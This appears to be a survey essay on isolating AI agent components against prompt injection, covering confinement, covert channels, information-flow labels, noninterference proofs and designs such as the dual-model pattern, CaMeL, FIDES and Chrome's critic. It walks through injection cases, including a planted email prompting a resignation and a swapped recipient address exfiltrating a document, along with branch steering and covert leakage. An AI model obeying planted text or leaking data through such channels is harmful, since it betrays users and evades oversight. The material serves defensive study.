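# Whether architectural isolation holds when the isolated components are capable learners

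## What isolation promises and what it assumed about the isolated program

Architectural isolation means building an AI agent from separate parts, so that a failure in one part does not let an attacker take over the rest. An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, connected to tools that let it search a mailbox, open web pages, send messages or run code. Each part, or component, is usually a language model with its own permissions and its own context, which is the text it can read at a given moment. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers have worked for more than fifty years on how to run untrusted programs on important data. They had ordinary software in mind, whereas a language model is a capable learner whose behaviour changes through training, through what it reads in its context, and sometimes through memory that it keeps between tasks. Whether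 the older guarantees still hold depends on how much they relied on the isolated program being unable to change in these ways.

### Why developers split agents

An attack on a browser agent shows why isolation is needed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views pages, clicks and types inside a user's browser much as the user would. In a demonstration that CyberScoop reported, OpenAI's automated attacker placed an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated it as authoritative, and sent the resignation.

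This is prompt injection, an attack that plants text in data so that a model reading it will obey it as an instruction. OpenAI trained the agent against such attacks, but it also said, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The reason is that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The user's request and the stranger's email arrive as one stream of text, and the model predicts what comes next. Training can make the model obey the stranger less often, but it does not create that boundary.

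Designers therefore try to enforce the separation outside the model. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a tool for confining agents' code on Linux, attributes the danger to a single context that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. A legitimate step often needs all three, so isolating the whole agent does not help. It does help to split the task so that no stage both reads untrusted content and has network access. In the email case, a quarantined model without tools could read the inbox and return the dates of an absence, while a privileged model sends mail at the user's request and never reads the inbox. The planted instruction then reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything.

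Isolation is meant to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. *L3M* (2026), a design for a runtime that supervises agents, assumes that the model does whatever the attacker's planted text tells it. The hijacked model can still do damage within its grant, the set of actions the runtime permits, but it cannot act outside that set.

### The confinement problem

Isolation has to keep a component from passing information out as well as from acting. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), the classic statement of the first requirement, describes a customer program that calls a service program belonging to somebody else. The customer has to hand over some confidential data because the service cannot work without it. Access controls can stop the service from reading anything more, but they do not govern what it does with the data it already holds. Confinement means preventing a program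 that handles confidential data from passing that data to anyone not cleared to see it, in this case the service's owner.

Some leaks are easy to see, such as a file written into the owner's directory or a message to a process the owner controls. A leak through the bill is harder to see. The owner must receive a copy to charge for the work, and the service can encode data in the amount. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a tax program that files a return and also sends billing information to its vendor. Whether the charge ends in an odd or even number of cents could reveal one fact about the taxpayer to the vendor.

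Lampson thought that a restricted form of bill could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Eliminating it required a different arrangement, which he called masking. The customer, not the service, calculates the bill from published prices, and the owner may accept or refuse it, as with a purchase order.

More subtly, the service can vary how much it computes and how often it uses the disk, and another program can read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson coined the term covert channel for channels like this one, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". He put the bill in a separate class of "legitimate" channels, but later writers often use covert channel for any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, which includes the choice of cents on the bill. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every covert channel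 in a system of even moderate complexity. Where closing a channel would take too many resources, he suggested bounding its capacity instead. The residual capacity is the number of bits that can still cross after all the known channels have been narrowed.

Two of his other rules matter for agents. A confined program must be memoryless, or it can collect data during one call and hand it over during a later one. If it calls a program the customer does not trust, that program must also be confined.

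### Labels for secrecy and trust

In the 1970s, researchers began using labels to protect whole systems of users and files. A label records how secret a value is or how far its source is trusted. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) presents the two main rules of the Bell-LaPadula model. A process may read only at or below its own level of secrecy, and it may write only at or above it. The write rule guards against Trojan horses, programs that do their advertised job and something else besides. In Sandhu's example, Harry gives Dick a good text editor that also copies a confidential file, which Dick may read, into a new file that Harry may read. Under the write rule, the copy must be at least as secret as the original, so Harry, who has no clearance, cannot open it. The rule applies only to programs. A person cleared for secrets may log in at a lower level and write an unclassified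 memo, because the model is based on the assumption that people can be trusted not to leak secrets but their software cannot.

Biba reversed the same scheme to protect integrity instead of secrecy, so information from a low-integrity source must not flow into a high-integrity object. Defending against prompt injection calls for this version. The stranger's email is the low-integrity source, and the command to send a letter is the high-integrity object.

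Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave both a common mathematical form. It consists of a finite set of labels, a relation → that defines which labels may flow to which, and an operator ⊕ that gives the label of a combination. A program can securely compute a value from *a* and *b* and store it in *c* only if label(*a*) ⊕ label(*b*) → label(*c*). The operator takes the least upper bound, so the result is at least as restricted as each input. For example, combining a trusted request with an address taken from an untrusted email gives an untrusted result. Information-flow control means carrying labels through every computation in this way and refusing actions whose inputs have the wrong label.

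Information flow through a language model can only be tracked coarsely, because nobody can reliably say which words of the output depended on which words of the input. Sandhu's rule for such cases is to assume that a flow occurs wherever one is possible. Once the model has read one untrusted document, everything it writes afterwards is therefore untrusted. A useful system then needs some form of endorsement, which is a deliberate, recorded decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted, and the guarantee depends on somebody's judgement each time this is done.

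### Noninterference

Labels are a mechanism. The property they are meant to secure has a definition of its own, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called noninterference: what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see. Let *w* be the full sequence of commands that users give a machine, let *P(w)* be the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted, and let *out(w, u)* be what user *u* sees at the end. The first group does not interfere with the second if

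*out(w, u) = out(P(w), u)* for every *w* and every *u* in the second group.

For a single program, Smith describes an equivalent test in terms of memory. Start the program twice, with the same public values and different secret ones. If both runs finish, the public values must again be the same. This program passes:

```
secret = public;
public = 76318;
```

Public data may flow into the secret variable, and the public variable ends at 76318 whatever the secret was. This one fails:

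```
if (secret % 2 == 0) public = 0;
else public = 1;
```

No line copies the secret, but the public variable ends up holding its last bit. Denning called this an implicit flow because the choice of branch carries the information. If we replace "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted", the same test requires that no change to the email can alter the action the agent takes.

The definition covers only runs that finish, so a program that loops forever when the secret is nonzero satisfies it, even though anyone who can see whether the program has stopped can tell whether the secret is zero. The definition also ignores how long a run takes. Smith ran a short program that appears to do the same amount of work for every secret, and on one machine it took twice as long when the secret was zero because of how the processor cached its data.

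When a program involves chance, a sound definition must compare how likely outcomes are, not just which ones are possible. Smith takes an example from the security researcher John McLean, in which one thread writes a secret between 1 and 100 into a public variable, another writes a random number in the same range, and a coin flip decides which goes first. The variable can end up with any value in the range whatever the secret is, but it equals the secret with probability 101/200. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small formal language for building agents, states its guarantee in probabilistic form because language models are stochastic.

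Noninterference can also be too strict a requirement, because an assistant that answers email has to let the email influence the answer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but with a model that never obeys untrusted content.

### What practice assumed about the program

None of these definitions assumes that the confined program is well behaved. Lampson wanted to confine "an arbitrary program", and the Bell-LaPadula write rule exists to guard against Trojan horses. Assumptions about the program came from practice. Lampson's simplest sufficient rule was total isolation, under which the program calls nothing else, but he judged it impractical. Engineers who had to allow some communication could often rely on ordinary software having a fixed specification, being open to inspection,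 and having no aims of its own.

Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, had the compiler check each assignment and conditional in a program's text against the security labels and reject the program if any flow broke the policy. They proved that every program the compiler passes is secure, and they offered confinement as an important application. The compiler also rejects some harmless programs, because an exact test would have to solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which is impossible. Those rejections are acceptable when the text determines what the program will do, but a neural network's weights provide no such text. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that learnt agents generally have no complete behavioural specification, which makes exhaustive certification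 difficult in practice.

The assumption that an isolated program has no aims also let engineers treat a small leak as a small harm, because such a program has no reason to leak the most damaging fact in a record rather than any other fragment. Schroeder de Witt thinks this inference fails once the sender can reason about what to leak. A Trojan horse does serve an aim, but the aim is its author's, and the author ordinarily has to write the means of pursuing it into the code beforehand.

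Some guarantees don't depend on these facts. A component with no network connection and no tool for sending mail does not gain either by being clever. The guarantees at risk are those that rest on a review of the component, on expectations about how it will behave, or on the small amount it can leak.

### Three senses of "learner"

A model can be a learner in three ways, and a system may show one without the others.

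Developers may train several components together and reward them for a joint result. Such tasks usually have many equally good solutions, and chance differences in initialisation and training data determine which convention the components adopt. As Schroeder de Witt points out, an observer who cannot rerun the training generally cannot predict or reproduce that convention. Joint training therefore makes inspection much less useful, since a reviewer may read every message that crosses a boundary without knowing what it means to the receiver. It also undermines the assumption about aims, because the training has pushed sender and receiver towards a common goal.

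A model can learn within a context while its weights stay the same. Examples, corrections or error messages in its input change what it does, so its specification is no longer fixed. In the resignation case, the same model behaved like a different program after it read the email, with an aim that a stranger had supplied. Designers cannot simply switch this kind of learning off, because they deploy the model to respond to text.

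Stored memory is whatever an agent keeps from one task to the next, such as notes or summaries. It breaks Lampson's requirement that a confined program be memoryless, which he could assume because most systems of his day made it easy to enforce. Memory also means that an inspection can go out of date. A component that passed review last week may since have saved a note based on a planted email, and may act on that note in a task that involves no untrusted text. Of the three, stored memory is the easiest to undo, because a designer can wipe the component after every call, though this gives up whatever the memory was for.

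### What proofs, experiments and field reports can establish

A proof can cover every behaviour of a component, including behaviour nobody has thought of, but only within the proof's own description of the system. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Jonathan Millen recalls having just proved that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model when its designer explained how a high-level process could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota. The proof showed that the kernel followed the model's rules, but the quota offered a way around them. Goguen and Meseguer also insisted that the code implementing a design must be verified as well as the design itself. Proofs about learning components can also depend on conditions on the component's own behaviour. One theorem in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* holds for models that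 obey injected text on a schedule fixed in advance, so it does not cover a model that decides when to obey based on what it has read. A proof about permitted actions also does not show that an action was wise. The theorems in *L3M* limit what a tool call can do but do not address whether the model should have made it.

Experiments are better at refuting claims than confirming them. One successful attack disproves the claim that a design blocks attacks of that kind. Repeated runs yield an attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches its goal, but a low rate is weaker evidence because it holds only for the attacks and models the experimenters tried. For example, OpenAI's automated attacker receives a full trace of the victim agent's reasoning after each attempt and refines the attack over several rounds, so resisting a single fixed attack is little evidence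 that a design would resist this attacker. Experiments on learning have a similar limit. They can show that models are able to develop a signal under given conditions, but not how often those conditions arise in use.

Finding out whether anyone exploits covert channels in practice requires observing running systems. Millen noted that researchers could demonstrate the channels "in captivity", but for years nobody would say whether anyone malicious had tried to use them "in the wild", until Bob Morris answered "Yes" at a workshop. One confirmed case is enough to show that attempts happen, but a lack of confirmed cases is much weaker evidence that they don't. Lampson gave the reason in 1973: a customer can see wrong results when a service does its job badly, but a service that leaks data generally leaves no sign of it.

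## How agent designs isolate their models

Agent designs differ mainly in what the model that reads untrusted text may send back to the rest of the agent. A single request illustrates the differences. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) used this request to introduce CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, and Willison (2025) walks through the example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

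The agent has to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. In an undivided agent, a line that an attacker added to the notes could alter any later step or add a new one, such as forwarding the user's mailbox.

### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into a privileged model and a quarantined model, with ordinary software, called the controller, between them. The controller runs the tools, passes text to the quarantined model, and stores every result under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model receives the name but never the content.

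Bob's document would pass through the system like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the meeting notes. The controller finds them and stores the text as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks which document Bob wanted, according to VAR1. The controller puts the notes into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The same exchange for Bob's address produces VAR3.
4. The privileged model asks for the document named in VAR2, which the controller stores as VAR4.
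5. The privileged model asks the controller to send VAR4 to VAR3. Only now does the controller replace the names with the real values.

A planted instruction to forward the mailbox therefore cannot add a step to the privileged model's list. Willison expected the quarantined model to "have the potential to go rogue at any moment". Its output must never reach the privileged model, with one exception. When the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

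The pattern's weakness is that an attacker can influence what the variables contain. The planted line can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as VAR3, and the privileged model will then send the document to the attacker while following its own plan exactly. Since the document's name also comes from the notes, the attacker may be able to choose the file as well. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw, and Willison wrote that it was new to him. In computer security terms, the pattern protects the control flow (which steps the agent takes) but not the data flow (which values go into them).

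A longer value gives an attacker more room. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a quarantined model that drafts a reply to an email. Planted text could make the model hide confidential details in the draft or write a new injection aimed at the user's coworkers. Data can also leak through the user. The controller displays results on the screen, and Willison warned that a manipulated summary could trick the user into pasting private data into a hostile website. An image in the summary could leak data as soon as it loads, because its web address can contain the data. He therefore ruled out outgoing links and images wherever untrusted content might mix with private data.

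Willison's pattern has no separate policies to write. The developer decides which sources count as untrusted and has to make sure none of their text reaches the privileged model. Willison feared that a mistake there would waste all the work put into protection, and he called his own solution "pretty bad".

### CaMeL

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model, which has seen only the user's request, writes out the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program would look roughly like this:

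```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("last meeting")
doc_name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, str)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value, which CaMeL calls capabilities. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the tags record a value's sources and who may read it. The interpreter treats the address as coming from the notes, even though the quarantined model wrote it out, because the notes were an input to that call. The declared type is a weaker safeguard because it guarantees only that the answer has the form of an email address, which the attacker's address also has.

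Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. In an example from Willison, the agent may always read mail but may send it only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

Such a policy stops the theft of Bob's document, but it also stops the legitimate version of the task. Bob's real address comes from the notes, just as the attacker's does, so the source tags are the same in both runs. If Bob already has permission to open the document, a policy based on readers allows the call for him and blocks it for a stranger. But Bob may have asked for the document because he had no access to it, and then the user has to decide whether to approve the call. That approval is an endorsement in the sense defined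 earlier, and it protects the document only if the user checks the address.

In passages that Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain the policies, and that people who see too many approval requests start agreeing to everything. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits that he finds such policies hard to think through himself.

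The policies are usable because the model writes the program first. *The LLMbda Calculus* rebuilds CaMeL in its formal language and compares it with an ordinary tool-calling agent. In the ordinary agent, the model writes every argument after reading untrusted text, so a mail function that accepts only trusted arguments would reject every call. In the CaMeL version, the model writes the subject and body before reading any untrusted text, so they pass the check.

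The program may contain if-statements and loops whose conditions depend on what the quarantined model returns. Suppose the program sends the draft if Bob asked for a draft and the final report otherwise. Whoever controls the notes can then choose which document is sent. This is branch steering, in which untrusted data determines which of the trusted plan's existing branches runs. The agent still has control-flow integrity, meaning it follows only action sequences set out in a plan made from trusted input. *SPA* (2026), a newer design that also plans first, deliberately allows such branches. Its instructions to the planner recommend using the quarantined model for "lightweight classification to drive branching", although that model has no tools and no memory of the plan.

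CaMeL's policies also check only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that such policies cannot naturally express a rule about a whole run, such as one requiring the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. A long plan may also fail at its last step, after the agent has completed all the others. CaMeLoT therefore checks the program before the agent calls any tool. It converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to search the possible paths for one that breaks a rule.

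One rule in *CaMeLoT* bars direct messages to untrusted recipients. The paper also gives a short plan that extracts Bob's address from a chat channel and sends him a message. That rule would make the checker reject the plan before the agent read any messages. The checker returns the offending path, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. An attacker can't influence this exchange, because the agent has not yet read anything untrusted. However, the checker can reject some safe plans, because it assumes that a loop may stop or continue after any round.

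*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three other gaps, which lie outside the program: trust in the initial prompt, manipulation of the output, and side channels. Trusting the initial prompt is a problem whenever users paste in text they have not read, because any attacker's instructions in that text become part of the one input the planner follows. The side channels include the interpreter's running time, which can depend on confidential values. The proposed remedy, borrowed from cryptographic software, is to write code that takes the same time whatever the secret is.

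Debenedetti and colleagues also suggest that the quarantined model can be smaller than the planner, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program. It could even run on the user's own computer, so that the company hosting the planner never sees the notes. They recommend this for cost, speed and privacy. The design's security does not require the quarantined model to be weak.

### FIDES

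A program written in advance works well when the steps are known from the start. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system designed at Microsoft for an agent whose planner sees the result of each tool call before choosing the next. FIDES labels the planner's context and updates the label by Denning's rule, so reading the notes directly would make the context untrusted. A policy could then refuse any consequential call, such as sending a message.

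To avoid this, FIDES hides tool results in variables, but only where it has to. It compares the label of each field in a result with the label of the context and replaces the fields that would make the context less trusted or more secret. The planner might therefore see the date of the notes but only a variable name in place of their text. Bob's request could produce these calls:

```
find_meeting_notes("last meeting")                     -> notes_0
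query_llm("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes_0)  -> answer_0
query_llm("What is Bob's address?", notes_0)           -> answer_1
fetch_document(answer_0)                               -> document_0
send_message(to=answer_1, attachment=document_0)
```

Here `query_llm` calls the quarantined model. FIDES labels the decision to make a call separately from each argument. In the last line, the decision to send is trusted because the planner made it in a clean context, but the recipient is untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest a policy for messages that requires the decision and the recipient to be trusted, but not the text. That policy would block this call, as CaMeL's would.

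Their confidentiality policy checks whether everyone who would receive a piece of information is entitled to read it. When the agent combines two files, only people who may read both may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the other, only Bob and Carol may read the combination. The policy limits where the data can go, but it does not prevent prompt injection, since planted text may still cause a call.

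A planner with a clean context can still make bad decisions. In one banking task, Costa and colleagues' agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the subject lines but left amounts and dates visible. The model judged a large payment suspicious without looking at its subject and changed the password. Costa and colleagues count this decision as a mistake, even though no untrusted text had influenced the model and it had broken no policy.

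**Small values.** Some requests require the planner to get information from untrusted text. If the user says "send Bob the document if he asked for one", the planner's next step depends on whether Bob asked. The planner can open the notes with a tool called `inspect`, but this makes its context untrusted. FIDES also lets the planner request an answer of a fixed type from the quarantined model and inspect only that answer. Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format, ensures that the answer here is either "true" or "false".

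FIDES then adds the type to the label. It orders types by how much information they can carry:

*bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string*

A yes-or-no answer from an untrusted public source gets the label *((U, L), bool)*, where *U* stands for untrusted and *L* for low secrecy. A policy may accept this label for a consequential action while rejecting *((U, L), string)*. The planner is still acting on untrusted data, but Costa and colleagues accept this because the influence is limited to one bit and a Boolean alone is unlikely to deliver an injection. The policy in effect endorses every answer of the right type in advance, without anyone judging the particular answer.

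A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so three options carry about 1.6. Twenty yes-or-no answers can together distinguish 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. Because the least upper bound of two Booleans is a Boolean, a context that contains twenty such answers has the same type label as a context that contains one. A developer who wanted to limit the total would need a separate counter. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested because most tasks in their benchmark did not need it, so their scores do not measure how safe the exception is.

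FIDES also leaks some information through the planner's choices. It controls data that passes directly into a tool call, but an observer who sees which calls the agent makes, and in what order, may infer something about the hidden data. Costa and colleagues considered a rule against this too restrictive, since it would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read something secret. They also treat the models as trusted, assuming an attacker who can tamper with the data that tools fetch but not with the models.

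In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an agent that sorts bug reports. A planted report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but the contents are labeled "private" and the comment tool accepts only public material. The framework therefore blocks the comment or, if the developer has chosen that setting, asks a person to approve it.

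Developers write both the labels and the limits into the code of each tool. If they forget to label a source, the framework treats its data as trusted and public, so the protection does not cover that source. Microsoft has asked users whether it should make this default stricter. The framework normally hides untrusted results from the main model, but developers can switch this off and rely on the policy checks alone. The quarantined model answers one question per call, which makes it similar to Lampson's memoryless program.

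### Simpler and more restrictive patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can. They describe six patterns, including the dual-model pattern and CaMeL's program-writing approach. The other four are simpler, and some could not handle Bob's request.

An **action selector** translates the user's request into one or more actions from a fixed list and never receives their results. A customer-service bot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the last order or open the password settings. Planted text in the notes cannot affect such an agent because the model never reads the notes. For the same reason, the agent cannot find Bob's address, so the developer would have to provide a ready-made action that looks up the address and sends the document.

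**Plan-then-execute** fixes the list of tool calls before the agent reads any data, but lets the results of earlier calls affect the arguments of later ones. If the user asks the agent to email today's schedule to a named boss, the plan already contains the boss's address, and an attacker can change only the text of the message. If the agent has to get the address from the notes, as it does for Bob, the attacker can change the recipient too. Even a short list of harmless-looking calls can do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose fixed plan is to search for files and move them. Planted text could lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

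In the **map-reduce** pattern, a separate isolated model reads each document and returns a very limited answer. To collect a month's invoices, for example, each model returns only "yes" or "no" for whether its file is an invoice. A later step gathers the files marked "yes" and emails them to the accounts department. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be included, but it cannot affect the answer for any other file. The pattern could pick out the right meeting notes from a large folder, but returning Bob's address, which is free text, would turn it into the dual-model pattern.

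**Context minimisation** defends against attacks in the user's own message. The agent turns the request into something structured, such as a database query, and deletes the original message before it writes the reply. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to grant a huge discount, the bot no longer has that instruction when it writes its answer. This does not protect against the planted line in the notes, which arrives later.

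The safety of these patterns depends on how strictly "limited" is defined. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model convert untrusted documentation into a bare list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, wondered whether even that was safe, because a function's name could itself read as an order to delete files. A name of 30 lower-case letters, digits and underscores can carry about 156 bits, compared with one bit for the verdict on an invoice.

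### An isolated checker in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser contains an agent, based on Gemini models, that opens pages, clicks and fills in forms for the user. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) names the dual-model pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations for the agent's design, but the design isolates a different part. The planning model reads web pages directly and is therefore, Parker explains, inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. Google isolated a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action before the browser carries it out. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. It can approve or veto the action, and after a veto it sends feedback so that the planner can try again.

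If the Chrome agent handled Bob's request, its planner would read the planted line along with the rest of the notes. If the line told the planner to buy something, the critic could recognise that a purchase does not serve the user's goal. But if the line only replaced Bob's address, the proposed action would still be an email with the right kind of attachment, and the critic has not read the notes that would show whose address it is. Parker writes that web content cannot poison the critic "directly", but it could still influence the critic indirectly, because the metadata describes an action chosen by a planner that has read the page. Parker does not list the metadata's fields, which would determine how much influence could pass this way.

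Chrome therefore has other defences. For each task, a gating function that never sees untrusted content decides which websites are relevant. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, so that data from the first can flow only to the second. The initial release tracked only the second list. A fixed check also stops the agent from opening web addresses it made up, which could contain private data, unless they are already known and public.

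Google sets these rules, and the user makes the final decision on sensitive steps. The agent asks for confirmation before it visits banking or medical sites, and tries to ask before it pays for something or sends a message. In Bob's case, this confirmation might be the only point where anyone could notice the wrong address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even an attentive user can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

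The critic was still part of the agent, now called auto browse, in August 2026. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again describes human approval for high-stakes steps and a model that sees only metadata, but does not say whether Chrome now keeps the separate list of read-only sites. Berschadski writes that the critic instantly vetoes an action if an injection tries to hijack the agent. This is a stronger claim than Parker makes in presenting the critic as one layer among several, and neither gives a rate at which it catches attacks. *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google extended auto browse in December to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India.

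These designs restrict the isolated model's tools, what it can read and the form of its answers, as the table shows. None of them limits how capable the model may be.

| Design | What crosses the boundary | In what form | What the designers assume about the model inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | The quarantined model's answers, which go to tools and to the user | Variables the privileged model cannot read, or a category the controller has checked | The quarantined model may go rogue at any moment |
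| CaMeL | The quarantined model's answers, which go into tool calls and may decide branches | Typed variables with tags for sources and readers | Planted text may control the quarantined model's answers, while the planner sees only a trusted request |
| FIDES | Hidden results, which go into tool calls, and small answers, which the planner may read | Labelled variables; a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list | Planted text may mislead the quarantined model, but a very small answer is unlikely to carry an injection |
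| Action selector | Nothing returns to the model | None | The model can do no harm with the listed actions |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results, which the model uses to fill in arguments | Free text | Planted text may control the arguments but not the list of calls |
| Map-reduce | One answer per document | A yes or no, a number or another checked value | Planted text may control the model that reads it, but no other |
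| Context minimisation | The user's request, without its original wording | A structured query | The model may obey planted text in the user's message if the text stays in its context |
| Chrome's critic | The planner's proposed action, and the critic's verdict in return | Metadata one way; approval, or a veto with feedback, the other | The planner is open to injection, and the critic can judge an action from its metadata |

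## Proofs that untrusted data cannot cross the boundary

A proof about these designs can treat the isolated model as a source of arbitrary text and show that the software around it behaves correctly whatever text arrives, so the guarantee does not have to depend on how capable the model is. Suppose the quarantined model is asked to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. It may return Bob's real address, an attacker's address, or a persuasive argument for sending the document somewhere else. The interpreter labels any of these untrusted, and nothing the model writes can change that label, however capable the model is.

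*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) represents the model as a function that takes the conversation so far and can assign any probabilities to the possible responses. The paper's theorem holds for every such function, so it covers a weak model, a highly capable one, and one that an attacker has trained. It also covers learning within a context, because the conversation is the function's input. The theorem applies to stored memory if the program holds and labels it, but not if the model keeps information between calls outside the conversation, because its next response then depends on something that is not part of the function's input.

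### What the designers of FIDES and CaMeL proved

Costa and colleagues proved a theorem about one agent loop. In each round, the planner queries the model, calls a tool or finishes, and the loop checks the labels before every tool call. The tools can be anything, but the structure of the loop is fixed. The property they proved is explicit secrecy. Take any run, or the first part of one, and write down the tool calls the agent made. Together those calls transform the stored data in some way, which we can call *g*. Explicit secrecy requires that

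*if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)*

where *d₁* and *d₂* are two possible states of the stored data, and *=_L* means that they agree on everything public. In other words, if someone repeated exactly the same calls on data with different secrets, the public part of the result would not change.

The condition "exactly the same calls" misses leaks through the planner's choice of calls. Suppose an agent reads a confidential test result and then posts one of two fixed public notices, depending on the result. Repeating either run's calls with the other test result would post the same notice, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy, yet anyone who reads the notice learns the result. Costa and colleagues accepted this kind of leak, called an implicit flow, to keep FIDES usable. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data, make the same compromise.

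Garby and colleagues object that the property is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. Agents are a clear example, since the text an agent reads can determine which tool it calls next, and a model's output can become a program. The theorem also assumes that the model gives the same response to the same conversation, and it covers only secrets. FIDES defends against planted instructions through its rule that a consequential call needs a trusted decision.

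Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL without a comparable theorem and called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's own model includes neither static checks nor formal verification. The interpreter's Python code is therefore the only full definition of CaMeL's label rules, which makes the rules hard to audit.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several communicating agents. It defines control-flow integrity and a notion of "CaMeL-security" relative to a chosen policy, and argues that the extended design satisfies both. The argument assumes that the software protects the channel carrying instructions. The current code may not always do this, because it builds on CaMeL's interpreter, which misses certain dependencies.

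### The LLMbda theorem

The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents. Besides ordinary computation, a program can add a message to a conversation, ask the model for a response, clear the conversation, or work in a temporary copy of it. To make a quarantined model, the program copies the conversation, clears the copy, and shows the model the untrusted text there. The theorem covers every program in the language, so it does not require work to be split between models in any particular way.

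Every value has a label, and the conversation has one that combines the labels of all its messages. A program-counter label records which data influenced the decision to reach the current line. If the model responds with code, the interpreter runs that code under the label of the conversation that produced it. Code that the model writes after reading an untrusted email therefore produces only untrusted results, unless trusted code later explicitly relabels them. The proof makes no assumption about what a hostile response might contain.

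To state the theorem, let *m* be the highest label an observer can see. Write *C* for a conversation, *e* for a program, and *pc* for the program-counter label. Two conversations or programs are related by *∼ₘ* if they differ only in values this observer cannot see. The expression *⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ₘ* lists the outcomes the observer can tell apart, with the probability of each. The theorem states that, for every *m*,

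*if C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁, then ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ*

where *⌣* means "is compatible with". To apply this to prompt injection, let the observer see only trusted values. The two starting points might then contain different emails from a stranger, and the theorem requires the trusted results to be compatible. To apply it to secrecy, let the observer see only public values.

Garby and colleagues call this property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI. Noninterference means that hidden inputs must not affect what the observer sees. The property is probabilistic because it compares the probabilities of outcomes, which McLean's two-thread example showed to be necessary. It is termination-insensitive because it allows a hidden input to affect whether the program finishes. A run stopped by a label check counts as unfinished.

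Compatibility makes the concession precise. Two lists of probabilities are compatible if a third list, *ω*, is at least as large as both for every outcome and still adds up to no more than one. Suppose a program answers "yes" or "no" after reading one of two emails:

| | "Yes" | "No" | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First email | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second email | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
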